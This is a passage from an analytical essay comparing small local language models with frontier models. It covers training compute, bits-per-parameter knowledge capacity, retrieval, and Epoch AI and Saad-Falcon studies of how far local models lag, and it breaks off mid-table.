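Gundlach and colleagues conclude that better methods have helped developers with a lot of training compute more than those with little. Small models may still have benefited substantially, because they can be trained with a lot of compute. Alibaba trained Qwen3 4B, which fits on a phone, with about 8.6 × 10²³ operations. That is more than DeepMind used for the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla and nearly a million times the 10¹⁸ in Forethought's calculation. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10¹⁸ operations would train a model of only about 90 million parameters.

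Scale-dependence is therefore a serious obstacle for a university group or hobbyist who wants to train a model from scratch, but a much smaller one for a large company that makes models for phones. Phone owners do not pay for the training and can benefit from methods that work only at large scale.

It is uncertain how much of each gain remains when the training text grows but the model stays small. Gundlach and colleagues increased model size and training text together, at 40 tokens per parameter, so their experiments don't isolate the effect of adding text alone. The individual changes also affect memory very differently.

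The better balance between parameters and training text gave a compute gain of only 3.7 times but reduced model size much more. For Chinchilla's training compute, the formula from Kaplan and colleagues recommends about 810 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and their constants predict a lower loss for this model, even though it is more than eleven times smaller. Developers can't repeat this reduction because they now train small models on far more text than that balance recommends.

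Mixtures of experts save training compute but add parameters that the user has to store. A sevenfold compute-equivalent gain from this design does not make a model seven times smaller, and could make it larger.

Multi-query attention lets the parts of an attention block share cached results, which shrinks the cache. Josephson estimates its compute-equivalent gain in training at about 1, meaning it saves no training compute, but the smaller cache can determine whether a long document fits into a laptop's memory. Converting a yearly gain in training efficiency into a yearly reduction in model size is therefore unreliable, even when the estimate of that gain is sound.

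Gundlach and colleagues did not measure gains from training after pre-training. They cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that the shift to reasoning models improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have, but made answers much longer. The VibeThinker results in mathematics show that small models have shared in this gain, though reinforcement learning may also work better at larger scale.

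### What Anthropic disclosed about its training compute

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's record of pre-training loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), giving outsiders an unusual look at how efficiently a frontier developer trains its models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's main figure, which is that Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new performance records. Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress and argues that training compute is no longer a sufficient guide to a model's capabilities.

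The statement supports the view that methods have improved quickly. It also affects the yearly estimates, because public guesses about Claude's training compute had typically been too high. If researchers assumed that a recent model used three times as much compute as it did, they underestimated the efficiency of its methods by a factor of three.

Some of the improvement doesn't appear in pre-training loss. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, according to Radar Digital, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different text, and the index scores come from different test settings, so only large differences are informative. The Sonnet results still suggest that reinforcement learning can add a good deal of ability without a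 better pre-trained model, which is encouraging for small models, whose size limits how low their loss can go.

Pre-training loss has also been falling faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines loss figures for 13 OpenAI models, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The loss curve alone can't show how much of this came from better methods and how much from larger models or more compute. Radar Digital adds that measured capability did not accelerate as much.

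Kaplan's figure does not mean that these Claude models are small. By the 6ND formula, the same budget fits models with very different numbers of active parameters:

| Active parameters | Training tokens with 10²⁶ operations | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 556 trillion | 18,500 |
| 450 billion | 37 trillion | 82 |
| 913 billion | 18 trillion | 20 |

The model in the first row would need about 15 times as much training text as Alibaba used for Qwen3, so a developer with this budget would probably choose a much larger model. The formula also leaves out inactive parameters, which take up memory but add little to training compute.

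Anthropic does not disclose its models' sizes. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir_Nesov guesses that the Opus 4 models have about 450 billion active parameters, in a mixture of experts that uses an eighth of its weights at a time. The full model would then have 3.6 trillion parameters and, at 4 bits each, take up 1.8 TB, about the combined memory of 56 RTX 5090 cards. This guess is consistent with a training budget below 10²⁶ operations. Nesov notes that the statement covers *most* of the year's models, so the largest ones, such as Claude Fable, may have taken more.

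The disclosure is better evidence of what frontier developers could do for local models. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on 36 trillion tokens takes about 6.5 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a fifteenth of 10²⁶. With a small part of the compute used to train one large model, a company such as Anthropic could apply its best unpublished methods to a model that fits on a graphics card. Local users would benefit only if the company also released the weights.

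## Factual knowledge and the lower limit on model size

Even if a frontier developer trained a 30-billion-parameter model with its best methods, the model would have limited room for facts. It could work out the answer to a mathematics problem, but it could not deduce when a particular museum opened, so it would need to have the date stored in its weights or look it up.

### Why some facts take up space

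A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities, so choosing among n of them takes log₂ n bits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses founding years as an example. If general knowledge places an institution's founding between 1500 and 2025, there are about 500 possible years, and picking the right one takes about 9 bits.

However it is trained, a model must store enough bits to specify the unrelated facts it recalls. Ten unrelated founding years at 9 bits each take 90 bits, which allows 2⁹⁰ different lists. A memory of 80 bits has only 2⁸⁰ states, too few to give each list its own, so for most lists the model would get at least one year wrong. A model does not need to store facts that it can work out from others, such as the value of 2¹⁰⁰, which it can calculate.

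### Two bits per parameter, or 3.6

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many such bits a transformer can hold, using random biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Ouro's developers later used biographies of this kind too.

| Detail | Equally likely values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 1.00 |
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
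| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Major | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| City of work | follows from the employer | 0 |

This adds up to about 47.6 bits per person, plus a few for the name. The measurement had four steps:

1. The researchers turned each person's details into English sentences, varying the wording and order.
2. They trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters from scratch, until each fact had appeared 1,000 times.
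3. They measured the loss only on the words that carried facts. A model that was certain of the right answer had learned all the bits. One that gave it a probability of 25 percent was still missing two.
4. They divided the number of learned bits by the number of parameters.

Models given enough facts to fill them stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. Changing the number or width of the layers, or removing the feed-forward networks, made little difference. After further training, the models could answer questions about the people, so they had not just memorised sentences.

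When each fact appeared only 100 times in the training data, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Junk text had a larger effect. With seven junk tokens for every useful one, the models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge, again with 100 appearances per fact. Labeling the useful text, much as a website's name might mark a reliable page, reduced the loss from 20-fold to twofold. Developers can therefore improve a small model's recall considerably with better training data, as long as the model has not reached its storage limit.

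Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a higher figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter by training models on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, and so contained 704 bits that no pattern could predict. As the researchers added strings, the amount that a model memorised rose and then levelled off at this figure. Doubling the numerical precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. The figure may be higher than 2 because random strings require no grammar and the researchers did not test whether the models could answer questions about them. The models were also tiny, with at most 20 million parameters.

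### What 8 billion parameters can hold

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold at most 16 billion bits, or 2 GB. That is enough for about 340 million of the invented biographies, not counting the names. The table gives the same calculation for other model sizes and conditions.

| Condition | Bits per parameter | 8 billion parameters | 30 billion | 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
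| Random strings | 3.6 | 3.6 GB | 13.5 GB | 450 GB |
| Facts seen 1,000 times | 2 | 2.0 GB | 7.5 GB | 250 GB |
| Facts seen 100 times | 1 | 1.0 GB | 3.8 GB | 125 GB |
| Facts seen 1,000 times, weights then rounded to 4 bits | 0.7 | 0.7 GB | 2.6 GB | 88 GB |

The last row matters for local models because most of them run at 4 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, while rounding to 4 bits with GPTQ cut it by almost two thirds. A gigabyte of 8-bit weights would then hold 2 billion bits of facts, and a gigabyte of 4-bit weights only 1.4 billion. A smaller model at 8 bits could therefore be the better use of memory for recall, although a larger model at 4 bits is usually better for reasoning. However, the test models were already storing as many facts as they could, and a model with spare capacity might lose less.

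Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks total at most 20.5 billion words. They believe this text contains less than 14 billion bits of knowledge (1.75 gigabytes), which a 7-billion-parameter model could store. Real models of that size store far fewer facts, because most facts appear too rarely in their training text and the same weights also have to store grammar and skills.

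If a trillion-parameter model held 250 GB of facts that nobody could infer, no combination of techniques would fit them into the 32 GB of an RTX 5090. Looping does not help a model store more facts, as Ouro's knowledge test showed. Mixtures of experts are more useful. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model with 32 experts had only 1.3 times lower capacity per parameter than an ordinary model, even though it used just 8.8 percent of its parameters at a time. A local machine can therefore keep facts in experts stored in slower memory, or in lookup tables like the one in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

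### Has recall improved at a given size?

Capacity experiments show how much a model could store, but not whether newer small models know more than older ones. To address this, Li, the chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, tested models on 1,400 obscure questions in a paper first released in April 2026 and later revised. The questions ask for facts such as the year a university was founded, or a named computer scientist's field and one of their works.

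Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of 200 by testing six models of increasing size. A question is in tier 4, for example, if Qwen3 235B answered it correctly and Qwen3 32B did not. Tier 4 therefore starts roughly where a large local model's knowledge ends. A model's overall score is the average of its seven tier scores.

Li then compared the scores of 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Scores rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of model size, which accounted for 91 percent of the variation (R² = 0.91). Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 15.9 points, so a 30-billion-parameter model should score about 24 points below a one-trillion-parameter model. Letting models reason before answering raised scores by only 2.3 points on average and did not improve scores on the most obscure questions.

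To see whether newer models know more at the same size, Li added release dates for 100 open models and fitted this formula:

score = β₀ + β₁ × log₁₀ N + β₂ × months

N is the number of parameters, and β₂ is the improvement per month at a fixed size. If the densing law applied to these facts, 3.5 months of progress would help as much as doubling the model's size, and β₂ would be about 0.0129. The fitted value was 0.0013 (95 percent interval −0.0004 to 0.0033), which is indistinguishable from zero. Over a year, the fitted value implies a gain of 1.6 points, compared with about 15 under the densing law.

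The interval leaves room for slow progress. The fitted value would mean that a model needs half as many parameters for the same recall after nearly three years, and the top of the interval would mean after about 14 months. Other tests have moved much faster, by Li's figures:

| Test | Open models | Gain at fixed size (points per month) |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 30 | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 25 | 0.82 |
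| MMLU (knowledge) | 30 | 0.58 |
| Incompressible Knowledge Probes | 100 | 0.13 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.03 |

Small models have improved faster on tests that depend more on reasoning. This pattern is more useful for judging the efficiency argument than any single doubling time.

### How far to trust the result

Li, the paper's only author, said in a reply to critics that AI agents had produced the first version in about four days and that it was not reviewed before release. The critics, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), found in *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that the code had raised negative tier scores to zero, although the paper stated the opposite. They also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, many of them about researchers who share a name with someone else.

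But the trend stayed flat when Sturb and LawrenceC repeated the analysis with controls for developers and model families, without the models used to set the tiers, and under both ways of scoring. The monthly change was always within 0.004 of zero. They add that the densing law was never meant to cover recall of rare facts, so the result limits the law's scope but doesn't refute it.

The choice of questions may favour large models. Li dropped about 15 percent of the candidate questions because a smaller model had answered correctly where a larger one had failed. This removes questions with disputed answers, but it also makes the link between size and knowledge look more consistent than it is.

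Refusals are another problem, because the revised scoring treats "I don't know" as ignorance. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1 percent, below the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 72.6 percent, but it declined to answer 85 percent of the tier 5 questions, compared with 15 percent for the older model. If newer models refuse more often, their scores may understate their factual knowledge. This probably does not explain the whole flat trend, because the first version also found no improvement, even though it deducted points for wrong answers and so favoured models that refuse.

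The trend also doesn't prove that small models already store as many facts as they can. Developers may not have tried to teach them obscure facts, because programming ability attracts more customers. The experiments with junk text suggest that trying could increase how many facts the models learn, up to a point.

Li also uses the line to estimate the sizes of closed models from their scores. These estimates are accurate only to within a factor of about three in either direction, and they are less accurate above a trillion parameters, where the line is based on two models. Li estimates that GPT-5.5 has 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters, Claude Fable 5 has 1.1 to 11.2 trillion, and Claude Opus 4.8 has only 74 to 753 billion. Li attributes the low estimate for Opus 4.8 to frequent refusals. When Sturb and LawrenceC corrected the first version, its range for GPT-5.5 fell from 3.2 to 29 trillion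 to 0.3 to 8.3 trillion. The estimates are too uncertain to establish how large any frontier model is.

### Looking facts up

A local model doesn't need to remember everything, because software can search documents or the web and put the best passages in front of the user's question for the model to use in its answer. Goedecke's *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?* points out that a model answering a question about someone's inbox doesn't need to run its calculations through weights that store the kings of England. Giving the model a short summary when a question does involve the kings takes far less computation.

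Phone hardware also suits this approach. English Wikipedia has about 4.5 billion words, which take up roughly 27 GB as plain text at six bytes per word. That is more than a phone's memory but fits easily in its storage, and the phone only has to load the pages it needs. Ten pages of 1,300 tokens each would add about 1.7 GB to the cache of Llama 3 8B.

Retrieval helps most with less popular facts, where small models are weakest. Li cites Mallen and colleagues (2023), who found that models are unreliable on such facts and that retrieval can supply what they fail to remember. Given the right page, a small model should do about as well as a large one on a question such as when a particular bridge opened.

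To look up a fact, a model must first detect that it needs to. When Google's smaller Gemma models failed obscure questions, they gave a confident wrong answer 89 to 97 percent of the time instead of declining to answer. The figure for GPT-5 nano and mini was 3 to 4 percent, so developers can train this fault out of a model. The model must then use the search tool competently, which small models often fail to do, especially after their weights are rounded to 3 bits.

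A harder problem is knowing what to look for. Suppose a program crashes because of a little-known bug in a library. A model that has read about the bug may recognise the symptoms, while one that hasn't may never suspect the library and so search for the wrong thing. The same applies to a maths problem that an obscure theorem would solve, or a patient whose symptoms fit a rare disease. Searching for the symptoms can help, but only if somebody has described them in similar terms.

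Questions that require combining many facts are also difficult for a small model that relies on search, because errors accumulate over a chain of searches. Each search also makes the user wait. Some insights come from noticing a pattern across hundreds of cases, and a model can't write a search query for a pattern it hasn't identified.

Without an internet connection, a local model can search only the documents stored on the machine. A copy of Wikipedia covers a great deal, but not this week's news or the manual for an unusual device. Frontier models can search too, and they are better at choosing what to search for. Lookup makes local models much more useful, but how much it narrows the gap with frontier models depends on how many tasks need only a few facts that are easy to find.

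### Karpathy's cognitive core

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks small models should be designed to store fewer facts. In a post quoted in *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits*, he describes a race to build a "cognitive core", a model with a few billion parameters that "maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability". The model would keep the methods of thinking and look up the facts it doesn't store.

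In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy argued that developers have to build huge models because most internet text is very poor, and that compressing it is mostly memory work. He suggested that the memorised material may even hold models back, since people are bad at memorising and so have to look for general patterns. Strong models could select or rewrite training text so that it contains mainly reasoning, and developers could then distil the result into a small model. Karpathy guessed that a model with a billion parameters might be enough for a very productive conversation, but put this 20 years away. He thought even that model would need some basic knowledge, because a model that has to look everything up can't reason internally.

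The plan depends on large models. In an earlier post from July 2024, which Willison quotes, Karpathy argued that demonstrations of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the training text. He concluded that models have to get larger before they can get smaller, because developers need the larger models to separate thinking from knowledge.

Goedecke doubts that anyone can fully separate reasoning from factual knowledge. People learn a technique from concrete examples and generalise only after much practice, so removing the examples might remove the skill. Good reasoning may also need many parameters of its own. Goedecke cites Anthropic research in which a small model had an internal pattern for "dog", while a larger one also had patterns for broader ideas such as "animal" and "pet". If reasoning relies on such abstractions, a tiny model may not have room for enough of them.

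The evidence supports Karpathy on narrow tasks. VibeThinker-3B shows that 3 billion parameters are enough to do very well at competition mathematics, and the Mano experiments show that a few layers can apply simple rules many times. Neither result shows whether a model with little knowledge can handle a legal dispute or an unfamiliar program.

Morris and colleagues found some support for the idea that limited memory encourages generalisation. Their models began to learn reusable patterns once the training text exceeded what they could memorise. But the training text for large models also far exceeds what those models can memorise, so this gives small models no particular advantage.

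### Byrnes's argument from the brain

*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) makes a bolder case based on the human brain. It gives a 75 percent probability that a gaming PC with an RTX 4090, the best consumer card at the time, could run a human-level AI at human speed. Human-level here meant matching the mathematician John von Neumann at inventing new science. The estimate allowed researchers about three years after discovering the method to make it efficient.

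Byrnes estimates the brain's computation from its roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between brain cells, each passing on a signal between 0.1 and 1 times a second. If each signal counts as about one arithmetic operation, the brain performs 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations a second. An RTX 4090 graphics card can perform about 8 × 10¹³. Byrnes thinks a sensible computer version of the brain would need far fewer operations, since copying a brain cell by cell is like multiplying two numbers by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator.

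Byrnes bases the memory estimate on a comparison with GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Byrnes guesses that GPT-3 would compress to 100 GB and that it holds 100 times as much knowledge of its kind as any person, so a person's knowledge of that kind would take up 1 GB. If about a tenth of the cortex stores such knowledge, the whole cortex holds about 10 GB. Someone who stored 100 bits a second for 25 years would also accumulate about 10 GB. The card can read 10 GB about 100 times a second, which Byrnes thinks is very likely fast enough for thinking at human speed.

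Byrnes called the 10 GB figure shaky in June 2024, after a reader pointed to people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who reportedly knew at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes raised the limit to 100 GB but kept the 75 percent, saying the estimate had always had room for such changes. It has less room than that suggests, because an RTX 4090 has only 24 GB of memory. An AI that needed the full 100 GB would not fit, and the card could read that much data only 10 times a second.

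Jacob Cannell objected that the comparison with a graphics card is misleading. A card reaches its top speed only on large, dense blocks of numbers, while the brain's connections are sparse. When a card runs a model for one user, the time it takes to read the weights limits its speed. Cannell calculated that a model with 10¹⁴ synapses would need about 100 RTX 4090s. Compressing the brain's knowledge would save memory, but using the compressed knowledge would take more computation. Byrnes replied that GPT-3 seems to need fewer operations than the brain's language areas for comparable work, which would be odd if the brain's bulky storage existed to save computation.

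Another commenter objected that the memory estimate is circular because it assumes that a 2022 language model already contains everything human-level language requires. The brain may also need more capacity to learn than to store what it finally knows.

Byrnes's largest doubt was that researchers might miss some important principle of the brain and make up for it with sheer scale. For the same reason, the argument has little bearing on today's local models. At most, the brain shows that *some* method could produce human-level intelligence on modest hardware, not that a transformer is that method or that distillation, looping and quantization will turn it into one. Byrnes was confident that an AI at von Neumann's level would need important new ideas. He also considered it essential that such an AI keep learning while in use, as people do, which a local model whose weights stay fixed after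 training does not do.

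## How far local models lag behind the frontier in tests and in use

Researchers have directly measured how far existing local models lag behind the frontier, whereas the argument from the brain concerns what a future method might achieve on modest hardware. Their results depend heavily on which models they count as local and on whether developers could have seen the test questions in advance.

### Models that fit on one graphics card

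The claim that an RTX 5090 can match the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier comes from an August 2025 Epoch AI study. The researchers first calculated the largest model each generation of consumer card could hold. They assumed 4-bit weights, which take about 0.54 bytes per parameter with overhead, and set aside about 7 GB for the cache of an 8,000-token conversation and 2 GB for other software. That gave a limit of 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090, which has 24 GB of memory, and 40 billion for the RTX 5090. They then collected published scores for the best open models under each limit and for the best models of any kind. They fitted a trend line to each group's top scores and calculated the average distance between the two lines.

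| Measure | What it covers | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Combined score on several tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Users' votes between two anonymous answers | 12.4 months |

The first three lags are not independent, because the Intelligence Index includes both MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. LM Arena shows the longest lag, and it is the only one of the four without a fixed set of questions. That fits Epoch AI's warning that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, although developers can also tune a model to please LM Arena's voters.

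Some of the study's assumptions probably make the lag look shorter than it would be for a user. Epoch AI relied on published scores and did not test the 4-bit versions that would run on the card. It also assumed an 8,000-token cache, which is small for reasoning models, whose answers can average 20,000 tokens. Epoch AI estimates that a cache for answers of that length would take about 16 GB. That would leave an RTX 5090 with room for only about 25 billion parameters, too few for the 32-billion-parameter models that set records in the study. Techniques for shrinking the cache would recover some of that space.

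However, Epoch AI counted only models that fit entirely in the graphics card's memory, which puts mixture-of-experts models at a disadvantage. Keeping some experts in main memory would allow larger models to run, but more slowly. Epoch AI expects this would shorten the lag modestly.

### The same scores as a gap

Epoch AI's data also show the gap between local and frontier models at the same date. The table gives the best score of any model that fitted on a consumer card, then the best frontier score, with the difference in brackets. The size limit for local models is 28 billion parameters for 2024 and 40 billion for 2025.

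| Date | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro | Intelligence Index | LM Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of June 2024 | 36 / 54 (18) | 57 / 75 (18) | 20 / 30 (10) | 1,286 / 1,343 (57) |
| End of December 2024 | 58 / 75 (17) | 71 / 84 (13) | 28 / 52 (24) | 1,286 / 1,398 (112) |
| End of June 2025 | 69 / 85 (16) | 80 / 87 (7) | 48 / 67 (19) | 1,363 / 1,458 (95) |
| Early August 2025 | 74 / 87 (13) | 82 / 87 (5) | 53 / 69 (16) | 1,382 / 1,461 (79) |

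The gap between local and frontier models narrowed most on MMLU-Pro, where frontier scores had almost stopped rising. From the end of 2024, local models gained 11 points on that test and frontier models gained 3. On the Intelligence Index, where frontier models still had plenty of room to improve, the gap was larger in August 2025 than in June 2024.

The size of the gap depends heavily on when it is measured, because it changes in jumps. On the Intelligence Index, it shrank from 24 points to 11 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. In early March, Alibaba's QwQ-32B reduced it to 7, and someone who compared the models that month could have concluded that local models had nearly caught up. Six weeks after QwQ-32B, OpenAI's o3 widened the gap to 19.

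LM Arena provides the best evidence that the gap was closing. Epoch AI's trend lines show local models gaining 125 points a year and frontier models gaining 80. The gap was 79 points in August 2025, so voters would be expected to prefer the frontier model's answer about 61 percent of the time. Many people would hardly notice that difference in an ordinary conversation.

### Scores from 2026

As of October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page listed no update of the consumer-card study. However, data from a newer study of downloadable models, also listed there and published by Epoch AI in May, allow a rough update. The data use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They include Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, that would fit on an RTX 5090 at 4 bits.

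| Model | Released | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 142.0 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open, too large for one card) | January 2026 | 148.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 156.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash (35 billion parameters) | February 2026 | 144.9 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 159.4 |

Qwen 3.5 Flash scored higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a year earlier, and lower than o3, released ten months earlier. That puts it 10 to 12 months behind the frontier, towards the upper end of the range Epoch AI found in 2025. The estimate is rough, because the uncertainty interval for Qwen's score runs from 141.0 to 151.4.

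The Qwen model scored nearly 12 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro. Kimi K2.5, a much larger open model that would not fit on a home machine, scored only about 3 points above Qwen and more than 8 below Gemini. In this comparison, the gap between closed and open models was larger than the gap between large and small open ones, so better compression would not have closed most of Qwen's gap to Gemini.

Independent scores for the newest local models are scarce. Epoch AI mostly tests models near the frontier, and its index leaves out models with too few public results. Google's Gemma 4 31B, for example, appears in the May data without an index score. People comparing current local models therefore often rely on developers' own figures, which Epoch AI found tend to be slightly higher than outside testers'.

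Laptops with more memory can run larger models. According to an article a user posted on Hugging Face, the best model for a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory was Llama 3 70B in May 2024 and a heavily compressed version of DeepSeek V4 Flash two years later. The score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 10 to 47 with no additional memory, which is more important than the article's claim that intelligence doubled every 10.7 months, more than twice as fast as Moore's law. That doubling time has little meaning because a score of 40 on the index does not mean twice as much intelligence as a score of 20.

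### Open models of any size

Reports that open models are only a few months behind the frontier usually refer to open models of any size. Anyone can download these models, but the best of them need far more memory than a home machine has. Epoch AI has measured their lag in several ways:

| Published | What Epoch AI measured | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Capabilities Index, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
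| May 2026 | Capabilities Index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | about 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cybersecurity index | 6 to 7 months |

On any given test, local models lag the frontier by at least as much as these figures, since the best open model a home user can run is no better than the best open model of any size. If the best open model is six months behind in cybersecurity, the best local model is at least six months behind.

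The four-month figure also depends on a lenient rule. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the most recent frontier model it had caught up with. Because index scores are uncertain, the researchers recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the samples. When they required the open model to have a higher index score, the lag rose from four months to six. Under the lenient rule, an open model with an uncertain score can appear to catch up sooner than one with a well-established score.

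Over the same period, the gap averaged 8 points on the index, with a 90 percent interval of 7 to 11. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The closed companies may be further ahead than this, because they don't always release their best models.

When progress is fast, a lag of a few months can mean a large performance gap. In the furniture test, models answered questions about 60 photos of people's progress in assembling IKEA products. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months. If the rise was steady, a seven-month lag corresponded to about 36 percentage points.

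A model can lag behind the frontier and still be very capable. GLM-5.3, the top open model in the cybersecurity comparison, is the successor to the model that Colibrì ran on a laptop at a tenth of a token per second. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

### Public and private tests

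Public test questions can end up in a model's training text. Developers can also train on similar problems or keep adjusting a model until its score improves. Researchers therefore keep some tests private. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse than closed models on private tests, and considers heavier tuning to public tests a plausible reason.

One way to measure the effect is to divide each test's scale into steps, usually of 5 percentage points, and compare the dates on which a closed model and an open model first reached each step. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview reached several steps on its release on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 reached the same steps on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months for each. In May 2026, this method gave a lag of roughly 4 to 6 months on nine public tests and 8 to 10 months on eight private ones. If the private tests are the better guide,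 public tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two. On both kinds of test, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

The private tests can also misstate the lag. Testers often run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and some of these companies may unintentionally serve a slightly degraded version. Some closed developers have also had access to questions that were supposed to be private. Both problems would make the lag look longer than it is. But private tests still consist mostly of tasks with answers that a program can check, and developers like to train on such tasks, so the lag in everyday work could be longer than these tests show.

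These figures cover open models of any size, but the problem could be worse for small models if developers tune them more heavily to benchmarks. Applying the same correction to Epoch AI's three shorter lags for consumer graphics cards would lengthen them from 6 to 7 months to roughly 11 to 13, close to the 12.4 months on LM Arena. The correction is only a rough guide.

### A million single questions

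Even if local models are a year behind on difficult tests, they may be good enough for most of the questions people ask. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested this with about half a million real chat queries, half a million scientific and technical questions, and two multiple-choice exams, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. Their estimate that local models can successfully answer 88.7 percent of queries depends on how they judged success and which models they counted.

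The AI judge compared chat answers with Qwen3-235B's. It was told to consider correctness, helpfulness, relevance, conciseness and creativity for open-ended requests, and only correctness for technical ones. For the scientific and technical questions, the judge checked whether each answer was correct and complete compared with a reference answer. The exams needed no judge because a program could check which option the model had chosen. The paper names GPT-4o as the judge in its description of the method, but Qwen3-235B in its list of limitations. If the judge was Qwen3-235B, it was comparing chat answers with its own.

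The results for individual models can be compared with those of frontier models from August 2025 and soon after. Qwen3 32B fits on an RTX 5090 when quantized to 4 bits, while GPT-OSS-120B needs a machine with much more memory.

| Test | Qwen3 32B | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real chat queries) | 76.1 | 89.2 | 81.9 | 89.5 |
| NaturalReasoning (scientific and technical questions) | 69.7 | 65.0 | 82.9 | 77.9 |
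| MMLU-Pro | 77.9 | 78.3 | 86.5 | 87.4 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level exam) | 56.5 | 55.3 | 64.4 | 66.5 |
| Average | 70.1 | 72.0 | 78.9 | 80.3 |

On average, the model that fits on one card trailed Gemini 2.5 Pro by about 10 points. The chat scores may be unreliable. GPT-5 scored 7 points lower than GPT-OSS-120B, a much smaller model from the same company, which suggests that the judge's style preferences affected the result. The reasoning scores, on which GPT-5 leads Qwen3 32B by 13 points, look more plausible.

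### Picking the best of twenty models

Saad-Falcon and colleagues get their 88.7 percent by taking the best of more than 20 local models for each query, and no single model comes near it. To match it, a user would need to have all the models installed and know in advance which one would succeed on each query.

The method also rewards lucky guesses, especially on multiple-choice exams. If 20 models each guess independently among ten options, at least one will be right 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88 percent of the time. Real models do better than guessing, and their mistakes overlap, so luck explains only part of the gap on SuperGPQA between the best single local model tested, which scored 51.5 percent, and the group, which scored 83.6 percent. On the reasoning tests, the local group even beat a group of frontier models. Saad-Falcon and colleagues acknowledge that it did so because they had more than 20 local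 models to choose from and only three frontier models.

A practical system would use a router, a program that predicts which model can handle a query. In the paper's simulation, four small models on a Mac shared the work with Qwen3-235B in a data centre, and the small models could handle 80.7 percent of the queries. Routing with 80 percent accuracy used 64 percent less energy than sending every query to the large model. This is a good argument for using local and cloud models together, but it assumes that the large model remains available for difficult queries.

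Success also depended on the kind of question. For 98.4 percent of the chat queries, at least one local model succeeded, compared with only 63.0 percent of the scientific and technical ones. Among scientific and technical fields with more than 1,000 questions, success ranged from 80.4 percent in education to 40.8 percent in architecture and engineering. Nearly half of the chat queries concerned the arts, design, sport, entertainment or media, so someone who mostly wants help with writing would get much more out of a local model than an engineer would.

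### How much of the gain came from hardware

The rise in local models' success from 23.2 to 71.3 percent does not depend on picking the best model for each query. For each year, Saad-Falcon and colleagues used one leading local model on one machine:

| Year | Model | Machine | Memory | Queries handled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | NVIDIA Quadro RTX 6000 | 24 GB | 23.2% |
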